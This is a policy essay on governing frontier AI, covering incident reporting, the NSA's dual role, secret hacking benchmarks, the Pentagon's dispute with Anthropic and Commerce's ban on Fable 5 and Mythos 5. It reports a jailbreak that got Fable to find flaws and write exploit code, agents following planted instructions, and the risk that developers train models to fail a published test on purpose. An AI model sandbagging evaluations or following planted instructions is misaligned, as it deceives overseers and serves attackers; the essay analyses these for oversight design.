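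In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber passengers and drivers while the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating an earlier breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and didn't disclose the breach for a year. In 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing the commission. We could conclude that companies need to fear punishment for hiding a breach, or that an active investigation made hiding this one more tempting.

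Lawmakers can require companies to report incidents and also limit how officials use the reports. When Congress provided for 72-hour incident reports to CISA in 2022, it generally barred regulators from using them to punish the operator. An operator is safer if it reports first, because if it stays silent, CISA can subpoena the facts and pass them to regulators or prosecutors.

The same approach could work for frontier AI. If a 72-hour deadline like the one in the FRONTIER Act had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to notify Australia 26 days earlier than it did. The regulator could still investigate the cause from the company's logs, as it would after an audit, but it couldn't treat the notice itself as an admission of fault. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian inquiry on 6 October that the company would support mandatory reporting, according to The Straits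 Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). A company apologising to a parliament has a strong incentive to say this, but the statement will make it harder for OpenAI to object later.

Compulsory reporting seems better than relying on goodwill. Compulsory reports would still be less candid than voluntary ones, because lawyers will read them before companies submit them, but nobody knows how much less.

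### Data that would settle it

To judge how open companies are with a body that can punish them, we would need to know what share of incidents they report, how long they take to report them, and how much the first report leaves out. A count of reports isn't enough, because it doesn't show how many incidents companies kept to themselves.

Comparing two independent lists gives an estimate of the share of incidents that companies report. Suppose victims and intelligence agencies discover 20 incidents in a year without help from the AI companies, and the companies had reported 12 of them. That suggests a reporting rate of 60 per cent. If the companies reported 30 incidents in total, there were probably about 50. The true number may be higher, because a company would find it hard to hide an incident that a victim has noticed.

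Researchers could then compare the rate and the delay before and after a change in the law. New York's duty to report begins on 1 January 2027, for example, so they could see whether companies become slower to talk to CAISI or the NSA after that date. CISA could also publish how many indicators private companies sent it each week during the 2025 lapse.

AI companies have written records of what their agents did, a kind of evidence that airlines and banks mostly lack. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for its own purposes. An independent auditor could draw a random sample from such records, look for break-ins, and check how many the company had reported.

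## Can an agency judge the technology it wants to use?

The director of the NSA sets the threshold for covered frontier models under Executive Order 14409. Unlike an independent auditor, the agency may want to use the models it judges. A model that finds flaws in software could help the NSA spy on foreign governments as well as protect American networks.

Critics expect an agency judging a technology it wants to use to favour whatever helps its own operations. Defenders reply that people who break into networks for a living will recognise a dangerous hacking tool sooner than officials who have only read about them. Both could be right, because an agency can have the best testers and still have a motive to ignore what they find.

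### Why agencies neglect some of their goals

*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) uses economists' research on employers and employees to explain why agencies with several goals neglect some of them. Agencies put their effort into goals that Congress or the President can measure and reward. They neglect a goal if progress towards it is hard to measure and interferes with the measurable ones. Biber's main case is the US Forest Service, which some observers accused of putting timber ahead of conservation. Officials can count logs more easily than rare animals, which often hide.

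This can happen even if nobody in the agency is lazy, corrupt or under an industry's influence. Biber also expects agencies to do better when pursuing one of their goals helps them achieve another.

In June the President told the security agencies to adopt frontier models faster. The NSA can measure its progress by counting the models running on classified networks, but it can't count the attacks that careful testing prevents. Where adoption and careful testing conflict, Biber's theory predicts that the agency will favor adoption.

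Judging a technology and wanting to use it don't always conflict. Testing a hacking model and using one take much the same skills, so an agency that does both may do both better. The two conflict when a finding would harm the agency's interests, for example if its testers discovered a serious danger in a model that its analysts relied on.

The bias could also make the NSA too strict. Under the order, developers offer early access only to models above the threshold, so an agency that wanted access to more unreleased models could set the threshold low.

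In *Crisis Bureaucracy* (2006), Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast described how politicians can make the neglect worse. They studied the Department of Homeland Security, which took in 22 agencies in 2003. In their view, President George W. Bush gave those agencies new security duties without matching budgets, forcing them to take resources from their older work. They suspected that he partly wanted this result, and that earlier presidents also used reorganisations to gain control over functions unrelated to the stated purpose.

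The Coast Guard, which enforces environmental and safety rules as well as guarding ports, was one of the 22 agencies moved into the Department of Homeland Security. Its regulatory work came under pressure after the move, according to Cuéllar's *Hidden Environmental and Regulatory Implications of Homeland Security*. Legislators from both parties had foreseen this and tried to keep the Coast Guard out of the department.

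A tight budget can weaken oversight whatever the president's motives, which are hard to prove. If Congress told the NSA to inspect AI companies but gave it no new staff, inspections and foreign intelligence would need the same people, and the agency would probably assign them to intelligence.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage a private nuclear power industry and to protect the public from that industry's reactors. The commission's success at promotion was easy to see, since utilities ordered dozens of reactors in the late 1960s.

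Safety research at the US Atomic Energy Commission suffered because the division that developed new reactors controlled the money. The regulatory staff wanted more research, but the division's head gave priority to a new reactor design. If a reactor loses its cooling water, an emergency system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. In tests on a small model in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, much of the emergency water escaped without reaching the core. At hearings that began in 1972, some of the government's own experts testified that they doubted the commission's cooling rules.

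The Atomic Energy Commission had separated its regulatory staff from its promotional staff in 1961, but both still answered to the same commissioners. In 1974 Congress voted to abolish it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation in January 1975, and a different agency took over developing nuclear power. Congress also gave the new regulator its own research office, so it no longer depended on the promoters for tests. Even so, the commission that investigated the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island thought some of the old promotional attitude had survived.

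The analogy with AI is strongest on funding. An office whose main job is to get AI into use shouldn't control the budget for finding out whether it is safe. The analogy is weaker in other respects. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted a whole industry to grow, while the NSA wants good tools and can get them from whichever company builds them. The commission could also refuse to license a reactor, but the NSA's ruling under the executive order can't stop a company from releasing a model.

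### The NSA and civilian encryption

The NSA has long judged technology that it also wants to exploit. It protects the US government's secrets and breaks other countries' codes, so it gains from strong encryption at home and weak encryption abroad. But Americans and foreigners often use the same products.

The NSA's advice on the Data Encryption Standard, which NIST's predecessor adopted in 1977, fits both views of the agency. The NSA indirectly helped with a part of the design that resisted an attack outside researchers didn't publish until about 1990. It also persuaded IBM, the designer, to accept a shorter key, which made it easier for an attacker with powerful computers to try every possible key.

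In September 1984 President Reagan gave the NSA's director a leading role in protecting government computers that held sensitive but unclassified information, including those of civilian departments. Many in Congress didn't want a military intelligence agency setting rules for civilian data. In the Computer Security Act of 1987, Congress made the agency that soon became NIST responsible for setting standards for these computers. NIST could draw on the NSA's technical advice, but it had far fewer cryptographers than the NSA.

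This imbalance mattered in 2006, when NIST approved four methods of generating the random numbers that computers use to make encryption keys. The NSA had promoted one of them, called Dual_EC, which uses two published constants, P and Q. At each step the method multiplies a secret number by Q to produce its output and by P to produce the next secret number. Suppose that whoever chose the constants made P equal to Q multiplied by some number, d. That person can take an output, multiply it by d, work out the next secret number and predict everything that follows. (P and Q are points on a curve, and nobody knows a practical way to calculate d from them.)

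Two Microsoft researchers pointed out in 2007 that Dual_EC could contain a back door, but NIST kept the method in its standard. In September 2013 journalists reported, based on documents Edward Snowden leaked, that the NSA had put a back door in the standard. Within days NIST advised against using Dual_EC, and it withdrew the method from its guidance in April 2014. The NSA has never publicly confirmed the back door, though a senior official later called the agency's continued support for the method regrettable.

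The weakness was also available to people outside the agency. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper found unauthorised code in its products. Researchers worked out that unknown hackers had replaced a constant in Juniper's version of Dual_EC with one of their own.

Critics of the NSA can cite Dual_EC as evidence of its motives, but the case also counts against the view that a civilian agency solves the problem. NIST was already in charge and approved the method anyway because it relied on the NSA's expertise.

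The classified hacking test differs from Dual_EC because companies don't build it into their products. They do build in random-number standards, so a hidden weakness in one lets the NSA into those products. Advice on protecting model weights is a closer parallel to Dual_EC, because AI companies would build it into their systems. A regulator that took such advice from the NSA would need its own specialists to check it.

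### Access to test and access to use

The NSA's August 2026 request for access to "all" models, reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), was partly about the voluntary tests. But ExecutiveGov also describes the plans of the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, as a way to acquire the best AI faster. Access could mean using a company's hosted service, running a model on government computers, or using a model to test the security of classified networks. This last use would test the networks rather than the model.

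A tester needs an unreleased model for a few weeks, often with its safeguards removed, on computers with no outside connection. An intelligence analyst needs a finished model for years, to work with classified information under a contract that specifies its permitted uses. A company might agree to the first arrangement and refuse the second. If it lends the NSA a model for 30 days to test how well it can hack, it has not agreed to let the NSA use the model to look for flaws in a foreign ministry's routers.

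A written agreement could protect that difference by keeping test copies away from the NSA's operational staff and requiring the agency to delete them after testing. Kosiba promised that humans would always check that the NSA's use of AI was legal. That promise is useful, but it covers how the agency uses models and doesn't show that its testers are impartial.

Security agencies haven't always tested their own AI well. At the end of 2023, Just Security's *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations* criticised the Biden administration for largely exempting them from its AI safeguards. It cited an inspector general's finding that Homeland Security had run five pilot programmes for monitoring social media without measuring whether they worked. The NSA's testers may be much better, but Biber would expect this kind of neglect from an agency that gets credit for adopting technology.

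### Deciding which flaws to keep secret

Suppose the NSA tests a new model on a popular router and the model finds a flaw nobody knew about. The agency can tell the manufacturer, which will release a patch, or keep the flaw secret and use it against foreign targets. A patch would protect Americans, but foreign users would soon have it too.

The US government has a procedure for this choice, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. It published the rules in November 2017. In outline:

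1. An agency that finds a new flaw reports it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends whether to disclose it.
2. Other agencies, including the CIA and the Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security departments, have five working days to agree or object.
3. If they can't settle a disagreement, a board with members from ten departments and agencies votes.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tries to tell the manufacturer within seven working days. If it keeps the flaw, it reconsiders every year.

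One remedy, which Biber calls "agency as lobbyist", is for a second agency to argue for a goal that the first tends to ignore. The process goes a little further by giving the other agencies a vote.

The NSA's record is mixed. It reportedly used EternalBlue, a tool for exploiting a Windows flaw, for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after someone stole the tool. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. In May the WannaCry worm used the stolen tool to lock computers around the world, including many in English hospitals that hadn't installed the patch. But in January 2020 the NSA reported a serious flaw in Windows' encryption software to Microsoft and let the company name it as the source.

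AI may find more flaws than this process can handle. The government reported disclosing 39 in 2023, and it keeps secret how many it withheld. Some members of Anthropic's pilot programme for Mythos reported at least 129,000 confirmed flaws between April and July 2026, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Anthropic hasn't published how many were serious, and the government's process doesn't cover flaws that companies find themselves. But if the NSA found flaws at a hundredth of that rate, the agencies would have more than 300 a month to discuss.

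Under the published rules, a confidentiality agreement with a private company may also restrict what the government discloses. An AI company that lends the NSA a model should therefore make sure their agreement lets the agency report flaws in other people's software.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the NSA's parent department, the Department of War, had a contract dispute with Anthropic and then declared the company a security risk.

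Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. Its terms let military users employ Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

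On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two separate laws.

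Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, also wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation. The department's rules for one of the two laws require a risk assessment by a different official, the under secretary for intelligence. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. In court, the department backed away from the claim that Anthropic could reach models it had already delivered. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael told the company's chief executive that they were "very close" to a deal.

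Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court and got opposite results. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the two laws define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | California district court, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk under the law | An adversary | Any person |
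| Why the department acted, in the court's view | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The appeals court majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Claude would fail in an operation and get people killed, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought FASCSA also required malicious intent. The majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and on a report that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. The California record makes both episodes look less serious. The researchers, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had told the department that it didn't object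 to the operation.

The designation that the appeals court upheld is still in force. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign suppliers to cover any contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

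The government has never treated Anthropic as a risk in every setting. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Defense Department was moving its classified AI work to other suppliers in September. But reports in April had already described the NSA using Anthropic's Mythos, and on 1 December Anthropic offered a newer version to approved security teams across the American public sector.

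The department has a reasonable argument about reliability. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but thinks the company shouldn't keep control over lawful military uses of a tool the military depends on. A military user has to ask whether a model will refuse an order in battle, which a civilian tester might never do.

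But the department could have dealt with that problem by buying from another supplier, which the California judge agreed it was free to do. According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI says its own contracts with the department rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. The exact wording may differ, but such restrictions evidently don't always lead to a designation.

In both courts' accounts, the finding of risk grew out of a failed negotiation. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was a risk because of its terms of service. Critics usually worry that an agency will go easy on technology it wants, but the dispute suggests that it may also treat a company harshly if the company won't supply the technology on the agency's terms.

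This dispute was about buying AI, and nothing public suggests that the NSA has let a contract influence its ruling on a covered model. But a developer negotiating with the Department of War now has reason to wonder whether the NSA might.

### Civilian departments have favourites too

Defenders of the security agencies can reply that civilian departments have conflicts of interest too. The Commerce Department exists partly to promote American business. When it reorganised CAISI in June 2025, it told the centre to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Officials with that job may not welcome a finding that a leading American export is dangerous. The FRONTIER Act would put its new regulator in the same department.

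Christopher Carrigan's book *Structured to Fail* examines three well-known failures by regulators with competing duties, according to a review from the Cato Institute. None of the regulators was a security agency. One, the Minerals Management Service, collected revenue from offshore oil while overseeing drilling safety, until the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 people in 2010. Another, Japan's nuclear safety agency, was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

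This reply is correct, but Commerce's conflicts are different from the NSA's. Commerce wants American companies to sell their models, so it might overlook a danger. It has no spies who would benefit from keeping a software flaw secret, and it doesn't need Claude for a military operation. Moving a decision from the NSA to Commerce would replace some bad motives with others. A commission outside both departments would avoid most of them, though it would still have to rely on others for its knowledge of hacking.

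The reply's strongest point is the last one, that a regulator separate from the experts may not understand what they tell it, as NIST found with Dual_EC. The nuclear regulator started in a better position because it inherited experienced staff and had its own research office. Biber warns that splitting an agency is often infeasible when its goals depend on the same work, which may be true of hacking and of testing models that hack.

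Biber's alternative is to leave the expert agency in place and have another agency check it. The executive order does this weakly, since the NSA's director can ignore the officials consulted about the threshold. Congress could instead let CISA overrule the director, which would be closer to what Biber calls "agency as regulator". He expects such powers to work better but to cause more delay and litigation.

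### Separation inside one agency

Britain keeps its cyber defenders inside GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, but gives them some independence. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), set up within GCHQ in 2016, has its own chief executive and a public office in London. NCSC staff can draw on GCHQ's intelligence when they advise companies and regulators, but they ultimately answer to the head of GCHQ, which also hacks foreign networks.

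In 2018 GCHQ published its procedure for handling software flaws, which starts from the presumption that the agency should disclose them. The NCSC's chief executive chairs the committee that oversees these decisions, and a senior judge, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, reviews how the procedure works. In May 2019 Microsoft credited the NCSC with reporting BlueKeep, a Windows flaw that could have let malware spread from computer to computer much as WannaCry did. GCHQ would surely have found the flaw useful. But we can't infer from one good decision how many flaws the agency keeps to itself, and that number is secret.

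In December 2013, after the Snowden leaks, a US presidential review group recommended a sharper separation, with the NSA's defensive branch moved into a new agency. The NSA instead merged its defensive and intelligence-gathering branches in 2016, then created a Cybersecurity Directorate in 2019.

The Atomic Energy Commission's experience suggests that separate offices aren't enough if the people who want the technology control the testers' budget. If the NSA keeps the hacking test, its testers should have their own budget and a chief who isn't responsible for operations. An outside inspector with a security clearance could also check a sample of rulings to see whether the agency treats companies that accept its contract terms the same as those that refuse.

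## Secret tests and the right to contest a decision

An inspector with a security clearance could check whether the NSA applies its hacking test evenly, but the public and any company that disagreed with its result would still have to take the inspector's word for it.

Governments have good reasons to keep such a test secret. Publishing it would show adversaries which attacks the government can detect, and it would let developers cheat. Suppose the test measures whether a model can break into 50 computer systems, and the NSA publishes the list. A developer that wanted to avoid a delay could train its model to do badly on those 50 systems without making it less dangerous to other systems.

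A company can't contest the result of a test it hasn't seen. For example, a model might get into a system during a test only because a tester left a password in a file. The company's engineers might spot that mistake in an hour if they were allowed to examine the test.

### Which parts need to be secret

It is hard to dispute that some of a test's content must be secret. The claim that the rules, decisions and reasons must also be secret needs its own argument, but people who argue about secrecy often treat the two claims as one. A university, for example, keeps its exam paper secret until students sit it, but it publishes the syllabus and the pass mark and tells each student the result.

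| Part of the process | How much secrecy it needs |
|---|---|
| Test systems, attack methods and answers | Full secrecy, since they would help attackers and let developers train for the test |
| Intelligence on what foreign hackers can do | Full secrecy, since it could expose a source |
| Threshold | A public description, such as "breaks into an up-to-date company network without human help", with secret scoring details |
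| Who decides, by when, and how to appeal | None |
| Ruling on a model | Secrecy until release, since the news could tell spies which model to steal |
| Reasons | A full version for people with clearances and a summary for everyone else |

The threshold is the hardest case, because a developer that knows exactly where it is can stop just short of it. The nuclear regulator solves this by publishing the general type of attacker that a power station must repel and keeping the details secret.

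### Criticisms of the classified benchmark

Executive Order 14409 keeps the whole benchmarking process secret, including the threshold. Hickok objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. No one can get the criteria or the results through a freedom-of-information request. A developer will presumably learn its own score, but its engineers may not if they lack clearances. A small company or a university researcher can't find out whether the NSA treats all developers alike.

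*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which publicly sets out when the AI Office may demand documents or evaluate a model. The paper accepts that governments can have legitimate reasons to see models early, but objects that outsiders cannot see the criteria.

The NSA's director also helps build the benchmark, sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warned that nobody outside the process would catch the director's errors, whether they delayed a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. The memo adds that secrecy may keep developers away from a voluntary scheme, since they can't tell what the test measures or whether competitors face the same one.

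The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic on 12 June weakened the argument that a right of appeal is less urgent here than it is for a fine. That argument assumes a wrong ruling does a developer little harm, because the developer can formally ignore the scheme and release its model anyway.

### The proposed repairs

The federation's first proposal is to separate the testers from the director. The Pentagon would assign the testing to federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The centres are private or university bodies that work mainly for the government and already have secure buildings and staff with clearances.

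A developer would give its model directly to one of these centres, which would test it on an isolated network and keep full logs. For each standard, the centre would report that the model exceeds the threshold, that it does not, or that the result is undetermined. The NSA's director would still make the final decision, but written findings from outside the agency would be on file. The Federation of American Scientists suggests planning for $30 million to $75 million in the first year and 15 to 30 evaluations a year, or $1 million to $5 million per evaluation.

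The research centres are financially independent of AI companies but depend on the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) notes that each must have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that supports it. Here that agency would be the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, which has been fighting Anthropic in court. A centre's engineers could still catch a technical mistake, and the director would find it awkward to overrule them without a reason. This proposal would therefore make the test more accurate but not much easier to contest, because the report would be classified and the memo doesn't give the developer a right to read or answer it.

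Under the second proposal, NIST would take public comments and then publish criteria for choosing "trusted partners". An applicant might have to show that it has a real role in protecting critical infrastructure, can keep the model secure, will log its use, and would bring a public benefit in proportion to its commercial gain. An applicant could do business with the developer, but couldn't be chosen for that reason. This proposal is much the cheaper one, with a one-off cost of about $2.5 million, and it reveals nothing about the test. A rural power company that the government turned down could at least point to the criterion it thought it had met.

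### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of security partners. On 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone.

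Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which Commerce privately tells one company that it now needs an export licence. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies that sell to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.
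- A Commerce regulation allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Both grounds were open to challenge. The regulation concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's restriction applied equally to Canadians and Russians. It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and in January the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access.

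Commerce could argue that remote access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because a foreign company can use that access to distil the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts this would work. Commerce's rules don't treat it as an export to show a foreigner inside the United States the version of a program that computers run, even though an engineer can reconstruct some of the source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, however, found the legal authority at least plausible, partly because a model's answers might be controlled technology if they help someone build a hacking tool.

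### The reasons the government gave

Lutnick's letter named a legal category of risk but gave no facts. Anthropic said that night, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards.

David Sacks, who had by then left his post as White House AI adviser, gave the fullest account of the government's case. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown officials the jailbreak, that they had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw Fable, and that Anthropic had refused. He described the result as a working cyber weapon. The partner was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic.

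Anthropic considered the jailbreak trivial. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to find some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Older and weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* quotes a person close to the company as saying that the government had also tested Fable before its release and approved it.

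Anthropic ran those comparisons itself and had a great deal of money at stake. The government could also reasonably worry more about weak safeguards on Fable than on an older model, because Fable was more capable. The two sides disagreed about the facts and had no agreed standard for deciding which facts mattered. The NSA's benchmark could not have settled the matter because it was almost certainly unfinished at the time, as Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) points out.

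Anthropic has since begun drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. None of these criteria needs to be classified. If Anthropic's comparisons are right, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first.

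### Could Anthropic have appealed?

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review* rules, a company harmed by one of the bureau's actions can appeal to the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs the bureau. If Anthropic had appealed, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler would have reviewed a letter signed by his superior. The bureau also excludes some actions from appeal, including its regulations, so Anthropic might first have had to show that the letter could be appealed.

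Going to court would have been difficult too. Section 4821 of the export-control law, *Administrative procedure*, exempts these decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the requirements for public notice and comment and the provisions under which companies normally sue agencies. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or went beyond what Congress allowed, but judges rarely accept the second argument unless officials clearly exceeded their authority.

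Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive exceeded the department's authority. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no judge ruled on whether access to a model is an export.

The government can often end a case this way. In an earlier dispute over arms exports, a company appealed, and the State Department stopped refusing its licence applications before the court ruled. The D.C. Circuit (2007) then dismissed the appeal as moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide. Courts make an exception for disputes that are likely to recur and always end too soon for a ruling, and a series of short bans on AI models might qualify.

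### How the ban ended

Negotiation ended the ban. On 26 June, Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research.

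Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" fits the view that the controls amounted to licensing.

On the day of Lutnick's second letter, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. In July, Kessler told a House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the order's voluntary process (S&P Global, 2026). A developer thinking of ignoring the NSA's test therefore has to consider how Commerce might respond, which makes it much harder to justify the test's secrecy by saying that the test is voluntary.

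Kessler also told the committee that nobody outside Commerce had needed to review the letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally examine applications for export licences, but they don't have to approve an "is informed" letter.

A formal right to a hearing might not have brought the models back sooner. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have 30 days to decide after a developer asked for a hearing, and Anthropic settled in 18 days. But Anthropic would have negotiated knowing that the Secretary would soon have to produce the evidence. Anthropic might have given up less, or Lutnick might have checked Amazon's claim more carefully before he signed.

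On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for much the same information. Their twelve questions, published in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), included whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when to restore access. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) calls on Congress to create an AI security review agency with its own emergency powers. He argues that without such a body, one company's unchecked claim about another can determine what the government does.

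### The halt to CAISI's reports

Days after Trump signed the executive order, reports emerged that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. These reports prompted Senator Budd's letter. Hickok called the instruction censorship of a civilian agency.

CAISI's earlier work suggests that testers can publish useful results without helping attackers. In September 2025 it published a long evaluation of DeepSeek's models, reporting that AI agents built on one of them were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they read. A company choosing a model could use that figure, and DeepSeek could dispute it.

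There was no such report on Fable. When House members asked whether the export bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI as the part of Commerce that assesses models. Anthropic announced that CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that good, it is hard to see why Commerce banned the model. Perhaps CAISI's full view was more qualified than Anthropic's summary, and even a short official report would have let readers compare the two.

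### Ralls and the unclassified evidence

Foreign-investment review is the closest precedent for a company losing something valuable because of secret evidence. In 2012 Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four small wind-farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the US Navy uses for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that reviews such purchases, decided that the deal threatened national security, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects. The government did not show the company the evidence or tell it what the threat was.

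Congress had barred courts from reviewing the President's decision in such cases, but in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) the federal appeals court in Washington held that a company could still challenge the procedure. The court ruled that before the government takes someone's property, it must tell the owner what it is doing, share the unclassified evidence and give the owner a chance to respond. The government could withhold the classified evidence. Despite winning on procedure, Ralls agreed to sell the projects in a 2015 settlement.

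The same rule would have helped Anthropic considerably. Amazon's report was a private company's research and probably wasn't classified, so Anthropic could have received it on the first day. But Ralls had already bought its wind farms, while the Supreme Court has held since 1904 that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. Anthropic could reply that the ban also covered foreigners living in the United States and, in practice, cut off every American customer. A court might also let the government act first in an emergency and show its evidence afterwards.

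The public gets less from *Ralls*. The evidence goes to the company, which can publish the parts that suit it.

### Lawyers with clearances

When important evidence is classified, a lawyer with a security clearance can read it on the company's behalf. Lawyers for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay have done this for years in a secure office near Washington, and they are not allowed to tell their clients what they read. Britain uses "special advocates", who represent a person's interests in closed hearings and normally can't talk freely to that person once they have seen the secret material.

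For an AI company, the lawyer would also need a technical expert with a clearance. Together they could find the password left in the file. They would have more trouble with a question that only the company's engineers could answer, such as whether an unusual result came from a bug the company had already fixed. Britain's highest court faced a similar difficulty in 2009 and ruled that terrorism suspects under house restrictions must learn enough about the allegations to instruct their advocates properly. The NSA could likewise tell a developer that its model had broken into a type of industrial control system, without saying which one or how.

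This would give a company its best chance of overturning a wrong ruling. The public would see none of the evidence but would know that someone had argued the other side.

### Inspectors general and intelligence committees

The NSA, like the Justice Department, has an inspector general, who investigates the agency from within and reports to its head and to Congress. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general published a long report, with the secret passages blacked out, on the FBI's secret applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. It identified 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications. The judges who approved the wiretaps had heard only the FBI's side.

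A developer that suspected unfair treatment could complain to the NSA's inspector general, who could compare the developer's test result with those of its competitors. The inspector general couldn't reverse the ruling, and a report might take a year or more, by which time the model would be out of date. The public would benefit more than the developer, because a published report could show whether the NSA had applied its threshold consistently. That benefit depends on the inspector general's independence, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025.

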